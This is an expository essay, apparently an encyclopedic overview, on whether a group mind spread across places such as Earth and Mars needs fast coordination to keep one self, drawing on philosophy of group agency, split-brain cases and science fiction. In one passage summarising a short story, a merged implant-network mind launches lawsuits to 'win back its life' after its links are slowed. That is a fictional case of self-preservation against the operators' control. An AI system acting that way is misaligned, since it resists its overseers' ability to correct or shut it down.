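# Speed of coordination and the unity of a group mind's self

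## Group minds, selves and the question of speed

A group-level mind is a mind that belongs to a collective and not only to its members. Candidates include ant colonies, companies, states, networks of computers and the hive minds of science fiction. Whether any of them has a mind has long been disputed. If a group can have a mind, a further question is what would keep it a single mind, with a single self, while its members are busy with different things in different places. One answer is that the members must coordinate fast enough to bring their goals back into line before those goals move too far apart. The rival answer is that a group does not need that kind of agreement to have a self.

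Suppose a mind has half of its parts on Earth and half on Mars, and must decide whether to spend the next ten years building telescopes or a town. Both halves favour telescopes at first. Then a drill on Mars strikes ice, and over the next hour the Martian half comes to prefer the town and tells Earth. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that the one-way delay between Earth and a Mars crew peaks at about 22 minutes. The Martian half may therefore wait up to about 44 minutes for a reply, and it keeps digging and thinking in the meantime.

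A worse problem arises about every 26 months, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. McBrayer and colleagues found that every Mars mission would face one disruption of two to three weeks. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Earth–Sun line could carry signals around the Sun, adding about five minutes each way. Without a relay, each half of the group mind has to act for those weeks on what it last heard the other half wanted. When contact returns, it may be unclear whether the halves are one mind that cannot decide about telescopes or two minds with a common past.

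### Parts, drift and refresh

A *part* is any member of the collective that processes information and acts partly by itself: a brain hemisphere, an ant, a person, an AI agent. Some philosophers require more, such as Evnine (2005), whose *Containing Multitudes* counts a group as a "group person" only if it shows characteristics distinctive of persons and its members are persons or something relevantly similar. An ant colony has no such members, but it can still be a candidate for a group-level mind. It is also the standard example of a *superorganism*, a group of organisms so interdependent that it functions as one organism. A *group agent* is a collective with beliefs, goals and decisions of its own, whether or not it is conscious.

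*Drift* is change in a part's goals or self-description that the other parts do not share. The ice caused drift because only the Mars half reacted to it. If both halves had come to favor the town together, the mind would have changed its plans without drifting. *Refresh* is any process that brings the parts' goals back into agreement, such as sending a message or a chemical signal, consulting a shared written record, or replacing a part that has drifted with a fresh copy. *Drift time* is the time unconnected parts take to differ by more than the group can tolerate. *Coordination time* is the time the group needs to bring its parts into agreement after a change.

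A *unified self* is one subject with one set of goals and one view of itself, shared by all its parts. A *distributed self* is a group identity held in roles, signals, records or a common design, without all the parts sharing one current state.

The line between one mind and several closely connected minds may be blurred. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, borrow a set-up from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*: a computer in orbit and 200 robots on the planet below, with thinking going on in all 201 places. There are 201 minds if the signals between them carry little and each receiver must process them heavily before acting on them, but only one if the signals are "swift and thick", so that it hardly matters where a given piece of thinking happens. They argue that in the cases in between, there may be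 no fact about whether there is one mind or 201. A system could tip from one pattern to the other all at once, as water freezes, but they see no reason to expect a tipping point in every such system, let alone one in exactly the right place. If they are right, slowing the links would usually make a unified self fade, with no exact moment at which it ended.

### Latency and bandwidth

"Swift" corresponds to a limit on *latency*, the time a signal takes to get from one part to another, and "thick" to a limit on *bandwidth*, the amount of information that can pass between parts per unit of time.

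Cheshire (1996), in *It's the Latency, Stupid*, explained the difference between latency and bandwidth for people buying home modems. A modem of the day had a latency of about 100 milliseconds. At 33 kilobits per second, ten characters take only 2.4 milliseconds to transmit, but they arrive after 102.4 milliseconds. Renting 80 telephone lines and sending one bit down each would increase the bandwidth but would not reduce the latency. Compression lets a connection with limited bandwidth carry more data. Cheshire compared the two properties to those of aircraft, since a Boeing 747 carries about three times as many passengers as a 737 but takes just as long to reach London.

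Better hardware could shorten a modem's delay, but it can't shorten the delay between planets, which is distance divided by the speed of light. Bandwidth can still rise, as NASA's laser link to the Psyche spacecraft shows. Lasers can carry up to 100 times as much data as radio, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Laser Comms Demo Makes Deep Space Record, Completes First Phase*. The link managed 267 megabits per second from 53 million kilometres, about the distance of Mars at its closest, and a sustained 6.25 megabits per second from 390 million kilometres. When the experiment ended, NASA JPL compared its data rates with household broadband in *NASA's Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025). The signal still took about 3 minutes to cross the shorter distance and about 22 to cross the longer, the same as radio.

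Both limits affect coordination time. Suppose a full description of what the Martian half wants and believes came to one terabit (an invented figure). Sending it at 6.25 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, and the 22-minute delay would hardly matter. If Mars sends only "town, not telescopes", the delay accounts for nearly all the time. Parts that already hold a copy of the shared goals can coordinate with short messages like this, much as a web browser keeps a copy of a page and checks only whether the page has changed. But agreement tends to take several messages, such as a proposal, an objection and a second proposal, and each is subject to the full delay.

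A delay is long or short only relative to the pace of thought. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg (1999) calculated from this, in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, that a human-like mind running on computers at normal speed could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it. Mars at its closest is more than 1,700 times that distance from Earth. The limit shrinks as thought speeds up. Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, considered people running as software a million times faster than a brain. They would have to live within about 300 metres of one another to converse with a round-trip delay that felt like two seconds. At that pace, a 44-minute exchange with Mars would feel like about 84 years.

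### Three meanings of "one self"

Someone who says a group has one self may mean that it has one stream of experience, in which everything it sees and feels occurs together from a single point of view. They may instead mean that the group represents itself as a single "I" and treats certain bodies and thoughts as its own. Or they may mean that the group keeps the same goals over time and its parts keep acting on them. A group could have any of these without the others.

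Companies and courts are familiar examples of groups with lasting goals but no stream of experience. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, counts them as agents and tentatively argues that they have no phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be one.

Split-brain surgery has produced something close to the reverse. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and some philosophers count two thinkers in the patient's head afterwards. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, calls them L and R. Both feel the same body from the inside and both move it, so each could distinguish itself from the other only by theorising, not immediately, as people distinguish themselves from their neighbours. If she is right, two thinkers can share what is in practice one sense of self.

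The case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins born in 2006 with a bridge of tissue between their brains, suggests that experience can overlap without selves merging. The novelist Peter Watts, in *HemiHive, in Hiding*, reports that Krista processes input from three legs and one arm, and Tatiana from three arms and one leg, but he still counts them as two people. He also complains that the public record consists of magazine profiles and documentaries with little science, so the case is better as an illustration than as proof.

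A single self-model does not require agreement either. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suppose that some of the robots see a field of flowers as 70 per cent blue and others see it as 60 per cent blue. The system as a whole could represent this split within a single view of itself, and perhaps feel it as ambivalence. A stream of experience also need not come with lasting goals. However densely the robots were linked, if an engineer overwrote their goals every morning, the system might have one point of view all day but no goal that lasted longer than a day.

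The choice of meaning matters a great deal for the Earth–Mars mind. If a single stream of experience needs its parts to exchange signals within a fraction of a second, a 44-minute round trip rules it out, but the same delay is negligible for a ten-year building plan.

### The argument from speed

No single work states the whole argument. Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, and Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, supply recent versions of the part about timing, though for unity of experience and not for goals. Assembled, it runs:

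1. Parts that act separately drift.
2. Only refresh undoes drift.
3. Refresh takes time.
4. If coordination time exceeds drift time, the parts stop sharing a self.

So a collective whose parts act separately keeps a unified self only while its coordination time stays below its drift time. How fast it must coordinate therefore depends on how fast its parts drift. If the two halves take ten years to grow apart, even a three-week blackout is harmless. If they can come to disagree within an hour, as they did over the ice, and agreement takes two 44-minute round trips, they will have drifted apart before they can coordinate.

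The separate parts of anything that learns plausibly drift apart, but this generalisation has exceptions. Two machines with the same goals, stored in memory that nothing can rewrite, could observe different things for years without their goals diverging. The writing on scattered minds also contains little measurement to support the generalisation. Henson asks how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up, and gives the example of the Roman Empire, which he thinks fell apart partly because its communications failed. He is unsure how far such cases apply to group minds.

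The claim that only refresh undoes drift is nearly true by definition, since refresh covers anything that restores agreement, although parts might also drift back together by chance. The drawback of so broad a term is that refresh need not involve any communication between the parts. For example, a constitution kept in a drawer counts as refresh, and it can keep two provinces aligned even if they never write to each other.

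Refresh takes time because signals can't travel faster than light. Failed links add another problem. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites Brewer's CAP theorem, by which a system of separate nodes can in general guarantee only two of three properties at once: that all copies of the data agree, that every request gets an answer, and that the system keeps working when its nodes lose contact. During the weeks when Mars is behind the Sun, the Martian half can either stop acting until it can consult Earth or act and risk contradicting Earth. Waiting long enough often removes the difficulty, as the same paper notes, but the group then takes longer to agree.

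The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Drift time depends on how much difference the group can "tolerate". If that just means the amount of difference at which the parts stop sharing a self, the premise is true by definition and gives no information about any actual group. Tolerance needs an independent measure, such as whether the two halves would make opposite choices when facing the same decision. The intuition behind the premise is common. In the fictional universe of Orion's Arm, for example, group minds split into smaller ones when light-speed lag makes a single mind impractical, but there the result is simply stipulated.

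### The rival view

The opposing view is that a group's self was never a single shared state, so delay cannot break one. One argument for this view starts from ordinary minds. *Maybe we're already part of a hive mind* (2025), a blog post about a television drama with a serenely united hive mind, objects that real animal minds are nothing like that. Stimuli compete for attention, impulses compete for control of the muscles, and "the self" is a name for the accumulated dispositions that settle these contests. If a single brain has no agreed state, it seems odd to require one of a group mind spread across two planets.

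Sandberg gives a more moderate version. Low-level systems in the brain handle most tasks quickly, slower high-level ones intervene when needed, and the conscious mind still experiences itself as one. He conjectures that more such layers would let much larger minds keep their high-level unity despite longer delays. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a similar hierarchy, in which each subsystem is synchronised internally and communicates with the others more slowly. The Earth and Mars halves could each think quickly and deliberate together slowly. This weakens the argument from speed but does not remove it, because the slow top level must still refresh its goals faster than they drift.

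An insect colony is the more radical model, since no ant needs to hold the colony's goals. Whether such a group is one individual must therefore depend on something other than a shared state. One proposal, from Fields and Levin (2018), defines an individual as a living system with more internal cooperation and less internal conflict than either its components or any larger system to which it belongs. Lightspeed's short story *The Twenty-One Second God* uses this definition as its epigraph. The definition requires no moment of agreement, but the Earth–Mars mind could still fail to qualify if each half is more harmonious within itself than the two are together.

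### What evidence could bear on the premises

Researchers can measure drift directly by separating parts that started out alike, such as fragments of a colony, branches of a company or copies of an AI agent, and recording how far and how quickly their goals diverge. The same experiments can test the premise that only refresh can undo drift. If parts diverged and then reliably converged again without messages, a common record or replacement, that would count against the premise. Physics sets a minimum time for refresh, and mathematical models can estimate how many exchanges a group needs to reach agreement and how that number grows with the group's size.

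The evidence that bears on the last premise depends on which kind of self is meant. For the single stream of experience, it comes from theories of consciousness and from patients with divided or connected brains. For the self-model, it comes from what the parts report about who they are after a link slows or fails. For lasting goals, it comes from the history of states and companies whose orders took months to arrive. A group would refute the premise if it kept one self, by an agreed test, while its coordination time was well beyond its drift time. If groups lost their identity when their communications slowed and nothing else changed, that would be evidence against the rival view. Choosing the test requires philosophical argument, because no measurement can settle what ought to count as one self.

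## The argument that a collective self needs fast coordination

Peter Watts, a fiction writer and former marine mammal biologist, makes the argument from speed most bluntly. In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?* series, he called consciousness "a function of latency". He notes that groups of neurons far apart in the brain fire in synchrony when a person is conscious. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the hemispheres have to communicate by a longer route through the lower brain. Watts holds that this produces two conscious entities, which develop different tastes, opinions and even religious beliefs. He infers that consciousness fragments when signals between parts of the brain take too long, so that an "I" becomes a "we".

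Watts gave the claim a specific time limit in *The Island* (2009), a novelette about a living membrane that surrounds a star. In a passage quoted in a Goodreads review, the narrator holds that an "I" exists only while all its parts are within a tenth of a second of one another, and that this is true of any circuit that processes information, on Earth or elsewhere. If the story's "corsec" is about a second, signals cross the membrane at 59,000 kilometres per second, so a single self could span roughly 5,900 kilometres. But the membrane is 1.4 times as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun. A signal would need about three hours to reach the far side, and the surface would have room for some 20 billion selves of the largest possible size.

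Split-brain surgery is weak evidence that a collective self needs fast coordination. Watts (2019), in *Hive consciousness*, describes the corpus callosum as a pipe more than 200 million nerve fibres thick. Cutting it forces signals to take a longer route and leaves far fewer fibres to carry them. Since the surgery worsens both latency and bandwidth, its effects can't show which of the two matters. Watts sometimes stresses bandwidth instead of speed. He told Lightspeed that if engineers connected two brains with "a fat enough pipe", the result would probably be one self "spread across two motherboards".

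A cleaner experiment would keep every fibre and only slow its signals. Watts suggests fusing the brains of twins at the neocortex (the Hogan twins are connected deeper down, at the thalamus) to see whether the lag across two skulls is too long for a coherent self. He is joking about doing this to embryos, and he offers computer simulation as the alternative. A simulation would let researchers lengthen the delays without changing the bandwidth, although Watts points out that an accurate one might be able to suffer.

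The figure of a tenth of a second is also doubtful. Joscha Bach, a computer scientist who works on theories of mind, estimates in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach* that a signal takes a few hundred milliseconds to pass through the whole neocortex. He adds that nothing in the brain works on the assumption that events happen simultaneously. If he is right, every healthy person exceeds Watts's limit and still has one self. Watts could reply that Bach is describing signals that pass from cell to cell, and that the limit should apply to the much faster long fibres between distant regions. But if the limit applies to the fastest available route, the detour through the lower brain might also be quick enough, and the split-brain patients would then no longer support Watts's argument.

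Watts's argument is mainly about the single stream of experience, since he uses synchrony to explain consciousness. Tastes and religious beliefs are evidence about goals and self-description, and one person can have conflicting opinions without becoming two people. His fiction separates experience from goals more clearly than his interviews do. In *The Twenty-One Second God*, a network of brain implants loses its safeguards and merges fifteen million people for 21 seconds at "zero latency". Some characters suspect that the merged mind was conscious only at the start, when it had absorbed a few hundred people, and lost consciousness as it came to know everything. Yet its goals outlast the coordination, since the lawsuits it launched to win back its life are still going through the courts weeks after the network's operators have slowed the links down again.

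### One mind or 201

Schwitzgebel and Nelson make a more careful case with their orbiting computer, Aleph, and its 200 robots, an arrangement they call an ancillary mind. They assume that computers can think and be conscious in broadly human ways, and that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only relay data from their cameras and microphones, there is one mind with many sensors. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes messages between them, there are 200 minds. The "swift and thick" test decides how many minds there are only when both Aleph and the robots do a good deal of thinking.

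One of their examples shows why speed would matter, though they don't argue at any length that the signals have to be fast. Robot A1 forms a plan to pick Flower 1 at the same time as a plan to pick Flower 2 arrives from Aleph. Each plan has a numerical strength, 3.4 for A1's and 2.6 for Aleph's, and the stronger plan wins regardless of where it came from.

Now suppose Aleph's plan has a strength of 5 but reaches A1 two seconds after the robot's hand has closed on Flower 1. The weaker plan wins because it was nearer the hand. If this happens regularly, it matters a great deal whether thinking goes on in Aleph or in a robot, and the system no longer meets the condition for being a single mind. The same delay would be harmless in a decision about which valley to survey next month. So "swift" has to mean quick relative to the decision the system is making, not within a fixed number of milliseconds.

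Such signals need not settle a disagreement like the one over the field of flowers. If sixteen robots judge it 50 per cent blue and four judge it 70 per cent blue, Aleph could adopt the majority figure, take the weighted average of 54 per cent, or keep both figures and give the majority's a probability of 0.8. If Aleph then broadcasts 50 per cent, the other nine platoons, which have never seen the field, receive this as new information. The four dissenters might accept it too, or they might compromise on 60 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Nelson allow for all of these arrangements, so in their version fast coordination provides access to one another's states but not, by itself, shared goals.

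Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument therefore supports a need for fast coordination in two of the three senses of a unified self, the one about how many streams of experience there are and the one about the self-model. When Aleph checks what robot A3 believes about the flowers, that is introspection if the two belong to one mind and communication if they don't. For cases in between, they think there may be no fact about whether it is introspection or communication.

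### Joining two minds a little at a time

The argument for such in-between cases has the form of a sorites, the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. If two plainly distinct minds were connected bit by bit until they were plainly one, it would be surprising if a single extra bit of connection turned two minds into one, so there are probably borderline cases along the way. The series could also vary delay, starting with robots that take an hour to reach Aleph and shortening the lag by a millisecond at a time.

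This is odder than ordinary vagueness about death, in which a dying person may be a borderline case between one person and none. An ancillary mind could definitely be at least one person without there being any fact about how many. Besides one and 201, the possible answers include 202, if the whole system has a mind in addition to those of its members, ten, if each platoon has one, or a large number of minds that partly overlap.

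The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that connection is what makes parts into one mind and that vague terms lack sharp boundaries. Philosophers called epistemicists think that a word like "heap" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover, and they could say the same of "one mind". Schwitzgebel and Nelson note this exception and consider three other ways to resist the argument.

The simplest way to count persons is to count bodies. Each of the 200 robots has one and Aleph arguably has one, so there are 201 persons regardless of how signals travel between them. The paper assumes this view is false without trying to refute it, because its subject is persons as thinkers. On its account, gaps in space are irrelevant if signals cross them "without meaningful delay".

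Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) gives some support for ignoring spatial distance. Scientists in the story propose to separate a man's hemispheres and connect them by wires. One character remarks that this treats the closeness of the hemispheres as inessential to the man's experience, just as they had already treated a real pond as inessential to his experience of a pond. But the comparison covers only distance. A wire that delivered each signal an hour late would change what each hemisphere did next, and so change the thinking itself. Rejecting the body view therefore does not weaken the argument from speed, though "meaningful" delay still needs a definition.

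A defender of the argument from speed could also insist on a sudden tipping point, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt every such system would have. For them, a change counts as a tipping point only if it affects how the whole system works and any intermediate design is unstable, quickly collapsing into one pattern or the other. They do not call such a tipping point impossible, and this reply would help the argument most. If some group did flip from one pattern to the other at a particular delay, that delay would be a natural place to draw the line.

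The last reply is that there may always be a definite number of streams of experience, even when nothing in the wiring marks the boundary. On this view, there either is or isn't something it is like to be robot A1, so the number of streams can't be indeterminate. Schwitzgebel and Nelson call this discrete phenomenal realism. They first object that it disconnects experience from everything else about the mind. Two systems could differ by a single bit of connection, yet one could have 201 streams of experience and the other only one. The two would still behave almost identically and give almost the same answers about their mental states, and no robot would report that it had just split.

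Their other objection involves a box that hovers between A1 and A2 and does most of the thinking for both. The box produces the sound of music and the taste of beer, while A1's own circuits add an itch and A2's own circuits add a chill. (These experiences replace the Greek letters in the original.) If there are exactly two minds, either they share one experience of the music or each has its own.

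- Sharing breaks a rule that most philosophers accept about experiences that occur together. The itch occurs together with the music, and the music together with the chill, yet the itch and the chill do not occur together.
- Copying means that the same circuits produce twice as much experience just because somebody has plugged in a second robot.

Suppose a switch turns off the itch and the chill, so that A1 and A2 have exactly matching experiences. If they become one mind, a trivial change has removed a person. Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate this with 200 robots that have 999,999 experiences in common and differ only in one faint local shape each at the edge of vision. On this view, someone with the switch could turn 200 minds into one and back again while hardly changing what anyone experienced. If A1 and A2 instead remain two minds, nothing in their experience distinguishes them.

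A convinced realist about experience could accept these drawbacks. The intuition that experiences come in whole numbers is strong, and many people will keep it even after considering the box example. It is much weaker for the other senses of a unified self. For instance, nobody expects two merging companies to come to have one set of goals at an exact moment. The gradual-connection argument is therefore most persuasive for these other senses, where the realist has least reason to object.

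### Counting persons

The number of minds makes a moral difference. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask how many people die if someone destroys the ancillary system, and who is bound when A3's mouth utters a promise. They also ask whether A3 throwing herself into a volcano on Aleph's instructions is suicide at another's command or more like a single person choosing to sacrifice a limb. If there is no fact about the number of persons, some of these questions have no exact answer.

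Delay makes it harder to say who is responsible for a promise. Suppose A3 makes her promise during an hour when she can't reach Aleph. If speed of coordination determines who made the promise, the system could escape any obligation by having a robot switch off its radio before speaking. Yet a company is often bound by a contract that an authorised employee signed, even if head office learns of it weeks later. This suggests that responsibility can depend on authority and lasting goals, and that we can assign it without first settling how many streams of experience there were.

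The paper ends with groups on Earth. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that it is not unreasonable to think that the United States literally has its own stream of consciousness. The worry is that Luxembourg, Delaware and the University of California, Riverside would then have one too. Indeterminacy offers a possible response, because consciousness could fade out as groups become less like a single interconnected mind. But a conscious United States is hard to reconcile with Watts's rule, because citizens take far longer than a tenth of a second to exchange thoughts. Anyone who takes the idea seriously has to reject that limit or extend it for groups as slow as a country.

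### Brains and rulers that fall out with themselves

The clearest illustration of drift is "Where Am I?" (1978), a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The narrator's brain is in a vat in Houston and controls his body by radio. Technicians have also built a computer duplicate of the brain. Both receive everything the body sees and feels, but only one sends commands to the muscles, and a switch determines which. While the two are synchronized, the narrator notices no change when he flips the switch.

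Then the two brains slip slightly out of step. Because they are now in different states, they respond to the same input a little differently, which widens the gap between them. The brain without control is trapped in a body that no longer does what it intends. When the narrator next flips the switch, that brain can finally speak, and it complains bitterly about the previous two weeks.

The two brains never exchange messages, so their agreement doesn't come from coordination. They agree for as long as they do because they began in the same state and receive the same input, but they have no way to correct a difference once it appears. The speed of correction matters because differences compound. If a discrepancy of one part in a million doubled every hour, it would be total after about 20 hours, and a daily correction would come too late. Hourly corrections would easily keep it small.

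The story supports the argument from speed as it applies to the self-model and goals, because after the slip there are two thinkers who each say "I" and want different things from the same body. It's less clear what the story shows about experience. Two machines that run the same thoughts in step might share one stream of experience or have two matching ones. Dennett's narrator says there would certainly be two people if the spare brain got its own body, but he leaves open whether there were two already.

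In Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*, the novel that inspired the robots, Anaander Mianaai rules an interstellar empire from thousands of cloned bodies that share one identity. After she orders the destruction of a people called the Garseddai, she comes to disagree with herself about what the empire should become. Some of her bodies work for reform and others against it, and each side hides its plans from the other. This conflict breaks up the self that consists of her lasting goals.

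The quarrel began because she was divided over what she had done, although the empire's size makes it easier for the factions to keep secrets. Faster links might have exposed the division sooner without resolving it. *Maybe we're already part of a hive mind* makes a similar criticism of the television drama it discusses, which seems to imply that people disagree only because they don't communicate enough. Better communication can't remove every conflict, since a carnivore that understands its prey still has to hunt.

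This exposes a gap in the argument, which treats refresh as only a matter of time and assumes that the parts will agree after enough messages. If the parts have conflicting interests, or have come to value different things, they may never agree. Coordination time then has no upper limit, and even zero latency would not help. Fast links may be necessary for a group to have one set of goals, but the group also needs parts that are willing to give way, or a rule for overruling those that aren't, like the strength numbers on the robots' plans.

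In *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness*, Bach (2025) holds that a collective agent becomes real to the degree that its members serve it and act coherently. His example is a family or a shared house whose members decide to act as one, and he mentions no required speed. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described humanity as a species that is "not very coherent" and faulted it for having no sense of duty to its own survival. In both cases he treats coherence as what matters, but he does not claim that a group self needs fast coordination.

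### A mind that is slow throughout

The main objection to the argument is that slowness alone seems compatible with having a single self. If every process in a brain ran a million times slower, including the signals between its parts, each neuron would still receive the same inputs in the same order, and each thought would still lead to the same next thought. Watts's tenth of a second would become about 28 hours, but nothing would change from the inside. If the original brain had one self, it is hard to see why the slow one would have several.

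In a Goodreads review of *The Island*, Mundy Reimer wonders whether scientists who simulated a brain and slowed it down enough would see a community of small selves, because neighbouring regions communicate so much faster than distant ones. Perhaps they would, but slowing everything equally doesn't change the ratio between near and far signal times, so the community must have been there at full speed too.

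Bach allows that slow minds could exist in nature. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes plants as having a control system that connects every part to every other and produces coherent behaviour, only much more slowly than an animal's nervous system. He thinks that if trees are conscious, they are probably conscious on a very different timescale from ours. But he also thinks the signals inside a tree may be too noisy to keep it coherent. Noise garbles the signals between parts, so it would do damage at any speed.

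The objection succeeds against any fixed limit. A mind could still be divided if its parts think quickly but the links between them lag, as in the group mind on Earth and Mars. If both halves ran a million times slower, the 44-minute round trip would feel like less than three thousandths of a second, and even a three-week blackout would feel like about two seconds. Internally, the mind would then be as well connected as a healthy brain.

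Dennett replies in "Fast Thinking" (1987), an essay directed at the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by carrying out a program by hand, without understanding the language. Dennett objected that anyone working by hand would be hopelessly slow. A system that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it may be. He granted that only relative speed matters. If everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but it would be helpless if it were then moved to our world.

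How fast a mind must think therefore also depends on how fast the world around it changes. The slowed Earth–Mars mind would have about five minutes' worth of thought to plan and carry out ten years of building. In every tenth of a second of its thinking, each half would receive more than a day of local news that the other half had not yet heard. The halves would react to that news slowly, which would limit how fast they could drift apart. But each thought would have to absorb far more news, and the news would rarely be the same on both planets.

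Dennett was writing about intelligence, and his point doesn't apply to every sense of a unified self. A mind that can't keep up with events is a poor agent, but it could still have a single stream of experience, in which a Martian dust storm seemed to last only a moment. The objection from uniform slowness therefore holds for experience, and probably for the self-model. It holds only in part for lasting goals, because a group has to keep acting on its goals while the world changes.

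A group might also slow down on purpose. If its two halves agreed that neither would form a new thought until it had heard from the other, they would never diverge. Bach pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that synchrony in the brain has drawbacks: the cells need more resources to run, the system needs more redundancy, and everything runs more slowly. A mind split between Earth and Mars would have to pause for up to 44 minutes in every exchange. Whether it could tolerate that delay would depend on how much usually happens on Mars in that time.

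## Group selves that do not depend on fast coordination

A group that can't pause between messages can write down what it has decided and stick to it. Parties, courts and committees work this way. Their members may meet for a few hours a month and hardly confer in between, yet outsiders treat each group as a single body with views of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that outsiders are right to do so. A puzzle about voting is central to their case that some groups are agents in their own right.

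### A party that contradicts itself

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes a political party that votes on taxes in March, defence spending in June and other spending in September. Suppose the party has three members and refuses to borrow, so it can spend more in one area only by raising taxes or spending less in the other.

| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
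|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
| B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's plan is consistent. A would pay for more defence spending by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes to pay for more of both. But the majority votes on each issue commit the party to spending more on both without raising taxes, which no member supports and the party can't do.

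List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a paradox that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract existed, and a different pair may find that the defendant's conduct would have breached it. Only one judge then accepts both claims and finds the defendant liable. According to List and Pettit, the problem can arise under majority voting and under any other plausible rule that settles the group's view on each issue purely from the members' views on that issue.

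In September the party can let the new vote stand and contradict itself. It can overrule its majority and refuse the extra spending, because its March and June decisions leave no money for it. Or it can reverse one of those decisions. Pettit argues that a party that tolerated contradictions or routinely reversed itself would become a laughing stock, since nobody could believe that it was pursuing any purpose. It must therefore often let past decisions settle new questions, whatever most members now think. Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction but leave many pressing questions unanswered.

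Pettit's most extreme case is a company whose three worker-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but two of the three accept each condition. If the company reasons from the conditions, it gives up a pay rise that every owner wanted to keep. Pettit concludes that the company has formed an intention that none of its members had. He doesn't think this requires anything mysterious, because the members' opinions and the procedure they accept fully determine what the company decides.

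On this account, the party's identity depends on its procedure and its record of past decisions. Its members don't need to share a current state of mind, and they can go months without talking. The record only has to reach the voters before the next decision that depends on it. A Martian branch voting in September could easily learn the results from March and June, and even a three-week blackout would do no harm if no related question came up during it.

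However, the order of the votes can cause drift. If the party votes on other spending in June and on defence in September, the same members with the same opinions have to cut defence, which is B's plan. If taxes come last, they have to raise them, which is C's plan. If two branches with identical members hold the three votes in different orders during a blackout, they will adopt different plans, although both have followed the rule and nobody has changed their mind. A group that relies on a record needs a single record, or at least a way to stop its branches from deciding connected questions separately.

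One way for a group to have a self without fast coordination is to divide the work. Pettit points out that many groups let the full assembly vote only on general matters and delegate the rest to officers or smaller bodies. In his view, members who don't vote still endorse the result if they could object or leave but choose not to. A group mind split between Earth and Mars could let its Earth half decide about telescopes and its Martian half about drilling, provided each accepted the other's decisions.

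Ranking its members can also help a group act consistently. In Evnine's example, a private receives one order from a corporal and a conflicting one from a major. The private obeys the major, and the army acts consistently even if the two officers never learn that they disagreed. Evnine argues that an ordinary person is a similar kind of group, made up of the same person at different times. People usually know more later, so they have reason to defer now to what they expect to believe later, though not if, for example, they expect a hypnotist to convince them that they are made of glass. Later selves can't send messages back to earlier ones, so if Evnine is right, a group can form a person without two-way conversation. But a person's earlier and later selves never act at the same moment, whereas two halves of a group can work against each other while they wait for news.

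### Rovane's agents without fixed boundaries

The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents but doubts that adjusting the results of votes can make a group an agent. In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) objects that people often vote the same way for different reasons, and that those reasons will lead them to vote differently later. The members are not responding to a common set of considerations, so their votes are unlikely to add up to one agent's reasoning.

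In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, Rovane (2017) proposes that agency rests on a commitment to overall rational unity rather than on voting. An agent exists wherever there is a commitment to resolve contradictions among one's beliefs, accept what follows from them, rank one's options consistently, and do what seems best given everything one thinks. This commitment can cover a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several lives together. On this account, a body or a single stream of consciousness is not enough to make an agent, and an agent need not have exactly one of either.

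Rovane's example is a philosophy department designing its PhD programme. If the members argue and then vote, they can only tell a student who asks why a course is compulsory that the vote went that way. The members could instead pool all their relevant thoughts and work out what these support taken together. The department would then have a reason to give the student, possibly one that no single member had reached alone. Rovane thinks such a department would literally be one agent. She claims only that people can form agents like this, and she does not offer her account as a realistic model for very large groups.

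Rovane considers it unimportant that the department has to reason aloud while a person can reason silently. She also plays down the direct control people have over their bodies, which lets them raise an arm as soon as they decide to. It matters far more, she argues, that someone can decide to give a paper at a conference next January, remember the decision when January comes, and still treat it as a reason to go. A group spread over two planets could carry out a plan like that, though it could never act as immediately as a person raising an arm.

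Her idea of commitment also applies to drift. On her account, people who break a resolution still hold it as long as they regard the lapse as a failure. This suggests a test for the Earth–Mars mind when contact returns after a blackout and its halves disagree about the town. They are still one agent if each half treats the other's reasons as considerations that they must weigh together, and two agents if each treats them as somebody else's wishes, to bargain with or ignore. The test doesn't depend on how large the disagreement is or how long it took to develop. If it is right, the halves could drift for weeks and still share a self, contrary to the last premise of the argument from speed.

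A commitment to unity can't make up for unlimited delay, though. Rovane holds that agents come into existence only by actually pursuing projects, with as much unity as those projects require. If new disagreements kept arising faster than the halves could settle the old ones, each half would spend nearly all its time acting on its own reasons, and their commitment would be hard to tell apart from a mere wish for unity.

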